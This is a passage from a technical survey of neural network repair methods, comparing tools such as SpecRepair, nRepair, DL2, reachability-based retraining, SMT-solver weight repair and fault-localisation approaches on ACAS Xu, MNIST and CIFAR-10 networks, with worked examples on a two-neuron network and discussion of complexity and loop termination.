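Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, DL2 and a solver-based method called minimal modification. DL2 (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) translates logical constraints into a loss and minimises it with ordinary gradient methods. It resembles SpecRepair's retraining stage but has no verifier at the end. To compare the tools fairly, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues checked every tool's output with ERAN. They gave each tool three hours per task on ACAS Xu.

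| Tool | ACAS Xu tasks repaired, of 36 | Median agreement with the original network | Median runtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | about 3 hours |
| Minimal modification | 0 | none repaired | timed out |

The agreement column, which the paper calls accuracy, shows how often the repaired network chooses the same advisory as the original on uniformly sampled inputs. It measures how well the repair preserved the network's choices, not whether those choices are correct. SpecRepair had much higher agreement than nRepair, though nRepair repaired one more network. The gap was even larger for the scores the networks give to advisories, where the median average error was 0.1 for SpecRepair and 1,996 for nRepair. nRepair tries to keep the chosen advisory but doesn't limit how much the scores change.

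The success counts are less impressive than they look because every success, including all 28 of SpecRepair's, concerns property 2. This is one of the weakest properties in the set, forbidding only that one particular advisory have the highest score. It accounts for 33 of the 36 tasks. The other three were property 7 on one network, and property 8 and a combination of five properties on another. No tool repaired any of these three.

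Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute DL2's poor result to its design, in particular its built-in loss, which is suited to classification, and its only stopping rule, a large fixed number of iterations. They tried five settings of DL2's constraint weight.

The image experiments used robustness properties, each covering every image within 0.03 of a given one. On a digit classifier trained on the MNIST dataset, when repairing around one image at a time, SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases, nRepair in 84 and DL2 in 10. Median test accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0% after SpecRepair and to 97.3% after nRepair. When repairing around ten images together, SpecRepair succeeded in all ten attempts, but median accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 images together, it succeeded in three attempts out of four. nRepair failed on every group of images.

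On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired 88, though DL2 took about six times as long. The network's accuracy was 58.6% before repair, and the median afterwards was 61.8% with DL2 and 69.6% with SpecRepair. The network evidently had room to improve with more training, so these figures don't isolate any accuracy lost to the repair itself.

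### Training on the whole unsafe set

SpecRepair trains on one worst input per property at a time. Yang and colleagues instead compute every unsafe output the network can produce and train on all of them together. They use reachability analysis, which represents the input set as a polytope and passes it through the network layer by layer. Each layer's weights and biases map one polytope to another. At each ReLU neuron, the method checks whether the incoming values across the polytope are all positive, all negative or mixed. If they are mixed, it cuts the polytope in two where the value is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets that neuron's value to zero on the other part.

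At the output, the method has one polytope for each piece of X on which the network is affine. It intersects each polytope with the forbidden set. Because the network is affine on each piece, the method can trace an unsafe output polytope back to exactly the inputs that produce it. The loss is then

> the sum, over all unsafe pieces and all their corners, of the distance from the corner's output to the nearest safe output

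The corners include the worst output of every piece. Using all of them avoids having to find the worst one, and they represent the extent of the unsafe region better than a single point does. In the two-neuron network, the only unsafe piece has corners at x = 1.6 and x = 2. Their outputs are 0 and 0.4 away from the safe set, so the loss is 0.4, the same as in the gradient repair above.

The computation can produce up to 2ⁿ polytopes for n neurons. The earlier version of the work saves time by enclosing each polytope's outputs in a larger, simpler set. If that set is safe, the method can discard the polytope without cutting it further. Yang and colleagues report that this made the analysis about five times faster and halved its memory use.

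Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Art*, use such enclosing sets during training, aiming to produce networks that are correct by construction. If training moves the whole enclosing set into the safe region, the real outputs are safe too. This avoids the exponential number of pieces, but an enclosing set also contains outputs that the network can't produce, so training may alter the network to remove violations that don't exist. ART can reduce this problem by tightening its enclosing sets.

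Yang and colleagues compared their method with ART on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one property. Agreement means the same here as in the SpecRepair comparison.

| Method | Networks repaired, of 35 | Mean agreement | Lowest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ART | 33 | 94.87% | 88.74% |
| ART with refinement | 35 | 96.23% | 90.38% |
| Reachability, safety loss only | 35 | 99.74% | 98.66% |
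| Reachability, safety and data loss | 35 | 99.83% | 99.38% |

The comparison slightly favours the last row, because Yang and colleagues tried six settings for each network and kept the best result, while ART ran with its defaults. But the version with only the safety loss used a single setting and no training data, and it still disturbed the networks far less than ART did. In some of ART's repairs, agreement fell below 20% before recovering. On one network that violated property 2 but already satisfied properties 3 and 4, ART changed the whole range of outputs covered by those two properties, while the reachability method barely altered it.

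The exact computation is slow where a property covers a large part of the input space. On 33 of the networks, it took about as long as ART, averaging 65.5 seconds against 71.4. On the two networks with properties 7 and 8, it took about two hours and one hour, while ART took little more than a minute for each. SpecRepair, with its three-hour limit, failed to repair these properties on the same two networks. The machines were different, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but retraining could evidently repair both networks given better information about where the failures were.

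An earlier experiment used HorizontalCAS, a related family of collision-avoidance networks whose training data are public. Yang and colleagues trained 45 of these networks and found that 11 broke at least one of three safety properties. They changed the outputs at the corners of the unsafe regions to the nearest safe values, added these corrected points to the training data and retrained the networks. All 11 became safe, most within a minute, with negligible changes in accuracy. Because the training data came from the system's original tables, accuracy here measures how well the networks reproduce the intended advice, rather than how closely they agree with a faulty network.

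The method also works with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues repaired three controllers that landed a simulated rocket on a barge but sometimes steered the rocket further into a tilt. They used the corners of the unsafe regions as starting states for new practice landings and penalised each unsafe action with the lowest reward in the controller's earlier experience. All 15 repairs, five per controller, succeeded within six rounds. The average reward rose in 11 of them and fell by 16.5% in the worst case.

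### Must the loop end?

Each of these loops stops when a verifier finds no more counterexamples, but removing one failure can create another. Boetius and colleagues asked whether the general loop must end after finitely many rounds. They first proved that if it does end, the final parameters minimise J, at least locally, among all parameters that meet the specification. This is because those parameters already minimise J among the parameters that satisfy the finite list of counterexamples, and requiring the remaining inputs to be satisfied as well can't lower that minimum.

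The loop must end if the satisfaction value is a linear function of the input and X is a closed polytope. This covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without activation functions. For such models the worst counterexample is always a corner of X. After the loop adds a corner to its list, the model satisfies the specification there in every later round, so each corner can appear only once. X has finitely many corners, so the loop ends. A similar argument covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron when X is a box, provided that the verifier returns a corner whenever several inputs tie as worst.

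The two-neuron network meets the conditions of the linear case if training changes only the output layer. It then remains affine on [1, 2], so the worst input is always x = 1 or x = 2. If training may also change the hidden biases, the fold in the graph can move into the interval, and the lowest output can occur between the ends. Since the fold may move again with every update, the loop could in principle keep finding new inputs.

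This is why the proof doesn't extend to neural networks in general. Boetius and colleagues found a network for which the loop can run forever when X is unbounded, because the counterexamples and the parameters both grow without limit. Practical specifications have bounded input sets, so their counterexamples can't grow without limit. Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop must end for neural networks with bounded inputs.

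They also proved that the verifier must return the worst counterexample, not just any counterexample. For example, suppose the model θ − x must be at least zero for every x in [0, 1], and the repair minimises |θ|. The answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst input reports x = 1 in the first round, so the loop reaches the answer immediately. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could report x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each round raises θ just enough to cover the latest input, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

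This danger did not arise in practice. On ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample. The loop needed more rounds, but searching for the worst counterexample each time took longer than the extra rounds did. Starting with the Basic Iterative Method was faster still, because it found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found more severe violations. The verifier was then needed only for the violations that remained.

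The theorem for linear models also requires step 2 to find the parameters that satisfy every listed counterexample with the lowest loss, which gradient training doesn't guarantee. Boetius and colleagues tested SpecRepair on linear regression models that locate entries in a database, and compared it with quadratic programming, which directly calculates the best repair whenever one exists. With the stricter error limit, 72% of the models met their specification after quadratic programming but only 58% did after SpecRepair, so retraining missed some repairs that existed.

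### Training a new network from corrected examples

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin use the loop to correct the training data instead of the network. In each round, they train a new network from random starting weights and use a solver to find up to 50 counterexamples. For each counterexample, they calculate the nearest output that the property allows and add the corrected pair to the data, along with up to 20 random variations that also satisfy the property. The loop stops when the solver proves that no counterexample exists. ProRepair (Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses counterexamples but keeps the existing network.

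Zavatteri and colleagues tested the method on a household robot. The network receives 28 facts about a room and scores how appropriate each of eight actions would be. It learned to do this from 11,050 examples rated by people. One property requires that mopping the floor be the least appropriate action whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The method produced a certified network in all 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate, after 16 to 65 rounds. The error on test data changed little, ranging from 0.059 to 0.066 before repair and from 0.061 to 0.067 after.

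The error changes so little partly because the property rarely applies. Only about 2% of the examples involve a child that close, and roughly three quarters of those break the property. In most of these cases, the certified network has to contradict the human ratings it learned from, but there are too few of them to change the overall error much.

A second property requires that mopping near a person never score higher than mopping near an animal. Because this property compares two situations, the solver has to check two copies of the network at once. Some networks met the property after two rounds, but others needed far more, and the learning rate made a large difference. A network with six layers of nine neurons needed 9 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 but 136 rounds, and more than 14 hours, at 0.0001. The longer run added 118,480 examples to an original training set of 8,840, and the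 test error rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

These networks have at most 100 hidden neurons, and training took most of the time in nearly every run. But in one run on the largest network, verification took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds, while the other runs on that network for the same property spent less than 40 seconds on verification. Since verification time can vary this much between networks of the same shape, results on small networks are a poor guide to how the method would scale.

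Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop might run forever, but argue that it ends with high probability. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy any property of the kind they consider, and that, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. This argument is weaker than a proof of termination. Learning-theory results typically guarantee a low error rate on inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whereas certification allows no violations, and the loop's new examples depend on where the last network failed. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a proof for particular classes of properties to future work.

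## Can a solver find corrected weights directly?

A solver can find corrected weights directly by treating some of the weights as unknowns in a logical formula. It either finds values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. Gradient training can miss a repair that exists, because it only follows the slope of a loss. The solver approach works on very small networks, but the computation needed rises steeply with the number of unknown weights.

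### A repair with one free weight

Let the output weight on h1 in the two-neuron network, originally 1, become an unknown w, while every other parameter keeps its value. The repair problem is then:

> There exists w such that, for every x in [1, 2]: w·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) ≥ 0.4

Both neurons are active on this interval, so the condition becomes w·x − 2(x − 1) ≥ 0.4. For any fixed w, the left side is affine in x, so its minimum is at an endpoint. At x = 1 the condition is w ≥ 0.4, and at x = 2 it is 2w − 2 ≥ 0.4, or w ≥ 1.2. The smallest sufficient change to w is therefore +0.2.

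| x | Original output | Output with w = 1.2 | Output with bias 0.4 instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The new weight changes each output in proportion to h1, so it changes the outputs for small inputs much less than the bias repair does and leaves y(0) at 0.

This calculation replaced a condition on infinitely many inputs with the single inequality w ≥ 1.2, a step called quantifier elimination. It was easy because the interval lies in one linear region, so only its two corners needed checking. Some region-repair methods use the same shortcut by solving linear programs over corners. A general-purpose solver has to eliminate x without knowing the regions in advance.

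### Why repair is harder than verification

A single input is enough to show that a fixed network breaks its specification, and running the network on that input confirms it. Problems whose solutions are this easy to check belong to the class NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof that verification is NP-complete and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

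A proposed repair is not easy to check, because checking it means solving a verification problem. The natural class for such "there exists, for all" problems is Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it had instant answers to NP questions. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP. If they are right, searching over the weights would still be hard even with a perfect, instant verifier.

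Cohen and Stricman state that the repair formula is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, but they give no proof or reference. A year later, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that a closely related problem, finding parameters that make a ReLU classifier robust around even one input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Marro and Lombardi's proof starts from a logical formula R with two groups of true-or-false variables, p and q. Deciding whether some choice of p makes R false for every q is a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. They build a classifier whose free parameters, each 0 or 1, represent p, and whose inputs represent q. At the centre of the neighbourhood, where every input is ½, the classifier always chooses class 0. Everywhere else in the neighbourhood, it chooses class 1 exactly when R is true. The classifier is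 therefore robust at the centre exactly when the chosen p makes R false for every q, so a fast method for finding robust parameters would also be a fast way to solve the logical problem.

The theorem assumes inputs of fixed precision, as in digital images, and concerns the worst case, so typical repairs could be easier. But Marro and Lombardi point out that logical problems of the "there exists, for all" form are also much harder in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems.

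The second difficulty is that unknown weights multiply other unknowns. Once w is free in the example above, w·x is a product of two unknowns. If the weight v from the input into h1 is also free, the term becomes w·v·x, and each further layer with free weights can add another factor.

Wurm shows that these products make verification hard even without ReLU. If every node outputs its weighted sum and the parameters are fixed, the standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time. But if each parameter can vary within a tiny interval, deciding whether some choice of parameters and input produces a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

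Biases avoid this problem because the network adds them instead of multiplying by them. A repair that changes only biases stays within Σ₂ᵖ, which follows from a 1985 theorem by Sontag that Wurm's classification is based on. For weights of limited precision, Wurm also places repair in Σ₂ᵖ. For real-valued weights, he can place it only in ∃∀ℝ, a class of problems with the same two quantifiers but with polynomial conditions on real numbers. He lists completeness as an open question in both cases. Cohen and Stricman work with real-valued weights, so their claim remains unproved for the problem they solve.

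### Cohen and Stricman's method

Cohen and Stricman keep the formula small by letting the solver change only a few parameters. They encode each ReLU as an if-then-else condition that sets the neuron's output to its incoming value if that value is positive, and to 0 otherwise. They then pass the formula to Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

An SMT solver first treats each inequality as a statement that may be true or false and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. It then checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together, and if they can't, it tries another combination. For example, given the formula y > 3x and (x ≥ 1.5 or y ≥ 1.5), the solver might choose y > 3x and x ≥ 1.5, which together force y above 4.5, and return x = 1.5 and y = 5.

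For products of real variables, Z3 uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman also tried eliminating the quantifiers with separate tools before calling the solver, but those tools failed even on their small networks.

The robustness property, stated with the true label, is a hard constraint that every solution must satisfy. If Z3 finds that the formula has no solution, no values of the freed weights can repair the network, and the engineer has to free different ones. When retraining fails, by contrast, the engineer can't tell whether no repair exists or the optimiser failed to find one.

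For the soft constraints that preserve the rest of the decision boundary, Cohen and Stricman set a threshold, the minimum number that the solver must satisfy. They compare three ways of writing these constraints:

- **Samples.** Each constraint requires the correct label at one training point.
- **Grid.** Each cell of a grid over the area of the training data must keep the original network's majority label, as described earlier.
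- **Voronoi cells.** Each cell contains all the points closer to one sampled point than to any other. Its required label is the one that the original network gives to the sampled point.

A sample constraint gives a formula whose only unknowns are the free weights, because the input is a known point. A cell constraint covers a whole area, so its formula also keeps the input as an unknown.

### Experiments on networks of 22 and 162 parameters

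The test networks sort points in a plane into two classes. The smaller has one hidden layer of four neurons and 22 parameters, and the larger has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and 162 parameters. Each repair attempt had a 600-second limit.

Cohen and Stricman compared the three kinds of soft constraint on the smaller network, which had to satisfy two robustness properties, the first around a point far from the training data and the second around a point closer to it. Accuracy, which was 99.5% before repair, is a weighted average over the training set, the test set and uniformly sampled points labeled by the original network. The table shows the attempts that let the solver change a single weight.

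| Property | Soft constraints | Successful attempts | Timeouts | Best accuracy | Average accuracy | Total solver time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Samples | 15 of 66 | 0 | 86.9% | 71.9% | 32 s |
| First | Grid | 9 of 44 | 9 | 86.0% | 60.2% | 6,397 s |
| First | Voronoi | 9 of 44 | 22 | 86.0% | 56.0% | 13,994 s |
| Second | Samples | 24 of 66 | 0 | 99.0% | 83.7% | 32 s |
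| Second | Grid | 10 of 44 | 10 | 99.0% | 65.6% | 6,234 s |
| Second | Voronoi | 10 of 44 | 22 | 96.4% | 60.7% | 13,843 s |

Sample constraints took far less computation. The accuracy columns are harder to interpret, because the solver never found a solution when it had to satisfy more than one grid or Voronoi constraint. The successful grid and Voronoi repairs could therefore move the boundary almost freely, while some of the sample attempts had to satisfy 250 or 400 of 450 constraints. The averages reflect this difference in thresholds as well as the kind of constraint.

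A second round of experiments used every training point as a soft constraint, and raising the number of these constraints that the solver had to satisfy clearly improved accuracy. With two weights free and the first property to repair, average accuracy rose from 65.9% when the solver had to satisfy one soft constraint to 97.0% when it had to satisfy 1,500 of the 1,562. But the number of weight pairs that gave a repair fell from 156 to 18.

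Freeing a second weight also raised the accuracy of the best repair of the first property from 86.9% to 99.3%. But the smaller network has 231 pairs of weights, and trying them at five thresholds took about 26 hours of solver time in total. The larger network has 13,041 pairs, so Cohen and Stricman tried only the pairs they could form from the best single-weight repairs, 45 across the two properties.

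They propose a general search along these lines, which starts with single weights and moves on to larger sets, skipping any set that contains a combination that has already failed. This saves time but discards good candidates, because a weight that can't repair the network alone may do so together with another. In their own results, only five of the smaller network's 22 parameters could repair both properties alone, and just 95 pairs include at least one of those five. Since 119 pairs succeeded, at least 24 of them combined two weights that had each failed alone.

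The comparison method was a simple version of the retraining loop from the previous section. After each failed check, it added 200 points from the region the property covers and 200 from the original training set. It ran for at most 20 rounds.

| Network | Property | Weights freed by the solver method | Accuracy, solver method | Accuracy, retraining loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 parameters | First | 2 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
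| 22 parameters | Second | 1 | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 22 parameters | Both | 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 parameters | First | 1 | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 162 parameters | Second | 1 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 162 parameters | Both | 2 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The solver method did better every time, by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. However, its figures are the best of dozens or hundreds of attempts, while each figure for the retraining loop comes from a single run. The loop took tens of seconds at most, while the solver took up to tens of thousands. Cohen and Stricman acknowledge that the loop would probably improve with tuning, for example of the mix of old and new points. The experiment shows that changing one or two well-chosen weights can preserve a small network's behaviour very well, but not that a solver is the best way to find them.

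### Minimal modification

Two years earlier, *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) had avoided both difficulties by solving a narrower problem. Its method looks for the smallest change to one layer's weights that gives the required classifications on a finite list of points. Using a finite list removes the "for all", and changing only one layer removes the products of unknown weights.

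The method uses an ordinary verifier but exchanges the roles of inputs and weights. When the input is known, so are the values that enter the chosen layer, and the unknown weight changes are multiplied only by constants. They can therefore serve as the inputs of a new network. For example, fix x = 2 in the two-neuron network and let the weights into h1 and h2 become 1 + a and 1 + c:

> y = ReLU(2 + 2a) − 2·ReLU(1 + 2c)

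This is a ReLU network with inputs a and c. The verifier checks whether its output can reach 0.4 when a and c both lie between −δ and δ. Any input it finds is a repair, whereas normally it would be a counterexample. With δ = 0.05 the highest possible output is 0.3, so no repair exists. With δ = 0.1 the output can reach 0.6. Repeatedly halving the gap between a δ that fails and one that works converges to the smallest δ that allows a repair, 1/15, or about 0.067. Repairing several points together requires one copy of the network per point, all sharing the same a and c, so the problem soon becomes large.

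Changing only the output layer is much easier, because no ReLU comes after it. At x = 2 the output is 2·w1 + w2, where w1 and w2 are the output weights on h1 and h2. Minimising the largest single change (the L∞ norm) raises both weights by 0.133. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) raises only w1, by 0.2, which is the single-weight repair above. Goldberger and colleagues solve the L∞ version as a linear program. They use a verifier for the L1 version because of its absolute values, although one extra variable per weight would make it linear too.

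Their main experiment shows how much damage a minimal change can do. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 watermarks. A watermark is a secret input that the owner trains a network to label in an unexpected way, so that copies of the network can be recognised. Removing a watermark means changing its label to any other label, so this is point repair without ground truth. In every case, the smallest change gave the watermark the label that the original network had ranked second. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary digits afterwards.

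| Watermarks removed together | Smallest L∞ change | Smallest L1 change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | not tested |
| 100 | 5% | not tested |

In an example illustrated by Goldberger and colleagues, the L∞ repair changed almost all of the 1,500 output weights slightly, while the L1 repair changed only one, but greatly. L1 repairs gave better results on average but were less predictable, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 97% after the removal of a single watermark. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely to disturb other behaviour. Their results support this only weakly, because the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect on the outputs.

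To satisfy a rule on a whole region, they run the method inside the same kind of counterexample loop, computing a new minimal change to the original network in each round. If the loop ends, no smaller change to that layer satisfies the rule, up to the tolerance of the search. They tried it on one ACAS Xu network that was supposed to advise a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions. The third repair changed only two output weights, by about 0.003 or less. They stopped the run after several days, with the verifier still checking that repair. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the fault was not confined to one small area.

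Later researchers criticised the method on these grounds. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues confirmed its limited scalability in their ACAS Xu comparison and attribute it to SMT solving. They also warn that changing weights this way may harm accuracy. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* objects that the method changes only the output layer and corrects only one input, but the method can change any single layer, and in one experiment it changed the labels of all 100 watermarks together. Most of the published experiments do change only the output layer.

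Goldberger and colleagues planned to remove the one-layer restriction by splitting a network into smaller ones, each with changes in a single layer. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later introduced 3M-DNN, a tool that can change several layers. Neither 3M-DNN nor the earlier tool by Goldberger and colleagues identifies which weights caused the fault, whereas NNrepair locates suspect weights before it calls a solver.

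## Can the faulty weights be located first and then changed?

Several repair methods copy the way programmers debug ordinary software. They run the network on inputs it gets wrong and inputs it gets right, score each weight or neuron by how much it contributes to the failures, and change only the highest-scoring ones. The scoring stage, called fault localisation, makes the search for new values much smaller. Cohen and Strichman's solver, by contrast, had to try hundreds of pairs of weights because it had no indication of which ones to change.

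A neural network's fault rarely has a single location, unlike a program's fault, which usually lies in a particular line. Changing either the output bias or the output weight on h1 repaired the two-neuron network. A high score therefore marks a place where a change should help, and different scoring methods can mark different places.

### Two scores that disagree

The two-neuron network fails on x = 2 but gets x = 1 and x = 1.5 right. The suspected weights are the output weights, w1 = 1 on h1 and w2 = −2 on h2.

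One score for a weight is its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the weight. At x = 2 the gradients are 2 for w1 and 1 for w2. Another is the size of the value that passes through the weight, which is 2 for both. By these scores w1 is more likely to be faulty, and raising it to 1.2 repairs the network.

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, also use the passing inputs. Their score for a weight w that carries the output h of an earlier neuron is

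> average of |h·w| over failing inputs − average of |h·w| over passing inputs

For w1 this is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and for w2 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so w2 is now the better candidate. The smallest sufficient change is to raise w2 from −2 to −1.6.

| x | Original output | Output with w1 = 1.2 | Output with w2 = −1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
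| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both repairs meet the specification on [1, 2], but the second leaves every output up to x = 1 unchanged. This difference comes from using the passing inputs, which show that h1 is active everywhere, while h2 is active only where the output is falling.

### Scores borrowed from software testing

Software testers have long used formulas that rank program statements by how often they run in failing and passing tests. *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies these formulas to neurons. It repairs quantised networks, which store their weights at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers, to save memory. A test fails if the quantised network and the original full-precision network give different labels. A neuron is involved in a test if it is active in one network and inactive in the other.

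One of the formulas, Tarantula, divides the share of failing tests that involve a neuron by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that involve it. A neuron involved in 15 of 20 failing tests and 8 of 80 passing ones scores 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.10), or about 0.88. A neuron involved in all 20 failing tests but also in 64 of the 80 passing ones scores only about 0.56, because its involvement is a poor predictor of whether a test will fail.

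An optimiser then looks for the smallest weight changes that make each suspect neuron active or inactive on the same test inputs as in the full-precision network. Song and colleagues report 24% higher accuracy than SQuant, a method that quantises networks without data. The repair uses the full-precision network as the reference for every neuron as well as for the final label, so it also reproduces that network's mistakes.

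### Arachne, CARE and VeRe

Arachne repairs a particular kind of misclassification, such as mistaking one specific class for another. It combines gradient and activation scores to select suspect weights, then searches for new values using a population of candidates. Each candidate's fitness score rises when it corrects failures and falls when it does worse on inputs the network already got right.

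For w1 in the two-neuron network, a suitable quantity to minimise is the shortfall at x = 2 plus the change in output at x = 1. This sum is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 for the candidates 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Differential evolution is a search method that makes new candidates by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. Adding a quarter of the difference between 1.3 and 0.9 to 1.1 gives 1.2, which has a sum of 0.2, the lowest possible. Particle swarm optimisation moves each candidate towards the best values found so far. Usman and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of Arachne, describe its search as a particle swarm, while Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe it as differential evolution.

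CARE scores each neuron by its causal effect, which is how the network's behaviour changes when the neuron's output is fixed at a chosen value and the rest of the network responds. In the two-neuron network, h1 and h2 both reach their highest values at x = 2, so both correlate with the failure. But fixing h2 at 0 makes the output x, and no input in [1, 2] then breaks the specification, while fixing h1 at 0 makes every input in [1, 2] break it. After scoring the neurons, CARE uses particle swarm optimisation to adjust the suspect ones.

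Sun and colleagues tested CARE on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network to force a chosen label. On VGG13, an image classifier, CARE reduced the success rate of three kinds of backdoor by about 98% each, but accuracy fell by 13.4% in one case and 5.4% in another. On the larger VGG16, CARE took more than nine hours to locate suspected faults and reduced the success rates by less than 2%. The developers of a competing tool ran these tests, so CARE's settings may not have been the best.

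VeRe ranks neurons using the bounds a verifier calculates. Suppose one hidden neuron's output may change by up to 0.25 at x = 2. Changing h1 gives final outputs from −0.25 to 0.25, and changing h2 gives final outputs from −0.5 to 0.5. Only h2 can raise the final output to 0.4, so h2 ranks first.

In a deeper network, later ReLUs make exact ranges slow to compute, so a verifier bounds each ReLU's output between two straight lines. If the incoming value z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For h2 on the whole domain [0, 2], z runs from −1 to 1 and the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. Such loose bounds can make a neuron look more useful for repair than it is.

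Ma and colleagues say VeRe locates faults more precisely when data are scarce, but it still needs clean examples for the repair. NNrepair, Arachne and CARE also need data beyond the failures. For classifiers, this usually means labelled failures and labelled examples that the network gets right, so these methods depend on known correct outputs. They don't suit a rule such as ACAS Xu property 3, which forbids one advisory without identifying the right one. Fairness is a partial exception, because an engineer can measure differences between groups without knowing the correct answer for each person.

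### NNrepair and correct behaviour inside the network

A label specifies what the last layer should output, but not what a neuron in the middle of the network should do. Usman and colleagues infer this from activation patterns. For many training images, they record which neurons in a layer are active, then use decision-tree learning to find patterns associated with correct answers. For each class, they select the pattern shared by the largest number of correctly classified images. They treat a neuron as suspect if its state on a failing input differs from the pattern for the correct class.

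Their worked example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. On every correctly classified input of class 0, the first neuron in the second layer is inactive and the second is active. On the misclassified input (1.5, 2), both are active. The first neuron receives

> 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875

and needs to receive zero or less. The score selects the weight of −1.5, so the solver looks for a change δ with 5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0. Any δ of about −0.32 or lower works, and the solver returns −0.4. The neuron switches off and the input receives the right label.

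Using the pattern keeps the problem small because the solver doesn't have to follow the change through the later layers. It also makes the repair less certain, because the constraint ensures that the listed inputs match the pattern, but the link between the pattern and the correct label is only a regularity in the training data. In the same example, another misclassified input has the same pattern as a correctly classified neighbour, so repairing the middle layer can't help. Usman and colleagues correct this misclassification by changing a weight into the output layer from 1.5 to 1.6. For repairs to the output layer, they write the correct labels directly into the constraints.

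Repairing all classes together would be too difficult, so NNrepair computes a separate "expert" network for each class. It can run the experts side by side and choose between their answers, or merge their changes into one network. For a middle layer, merging averages the changes to each weight, and the average may satisfy none of the experts' constraints. Running separate experts for a middle layer made classification almost eight times slower, or about three times slower when only three experts were kept.

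Usman and colleagues tested the method on ordinary images, adversarial images, and images with a backdoor trigger, a white square in the corner. The square makes the poisoned MNIST network output the label "7". The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network and test images | Accuracy before | Output-layer repair | Middle-layer repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, poisoned | 10.38% | +45.56 | +1.81 |
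| MNIST, adversarial | 28.37% | +10.40 | +3.87 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 96.34% | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 15.89% | +3.77 | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 81.04% | +0.16 | +0.03 |

After the gain of 45.56 points, the network still misclassifies 44% of poisoned images, and its accuracy on ordinary images is 3.11 points lower. Repairing the adversarial MNIST network lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 3.14 points. The gain of 0.20 points on ordinary MNIST digits amounts to 20 more correct answers in 10,000.

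These results are also the best from several methods of combining experts and several amounts of data, chosen by their performance on the test images. On the poisoned MNIST network, two of the four methods left accuracy on poisoned images at 10.38% in the run that produced the largest gain. An engineer would need a separate set of labelled images to find out which method works.

For an output-layer repair, the solver typically received only five failing and five passing images per class, plus up to 100 ordinary images in the poisoned and adversarial cases, and could change five weights. With more images or weights, the solver often found no solution. Z3 solved the constraints for each expert within a minute, but generating them took 15 to 60 minutes.

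### Why corrected examples prove nothing about a region

Correcting listed failures is point repair, so any guarantee covers only those inputs. If the only listed failure of the two-neuron network is x = 1.8, raising w2 to −1.75 corrects it, but every input above 1.8 still violates the specification.

Listing x = 2 instead would have worked, but only because the network is known to be affine on [1, 2]. A larger network may have thousands of linear regions within the input set, and changing an early weight moves their borders. The repaired network may then violate the specification on inputs where the original network met it.

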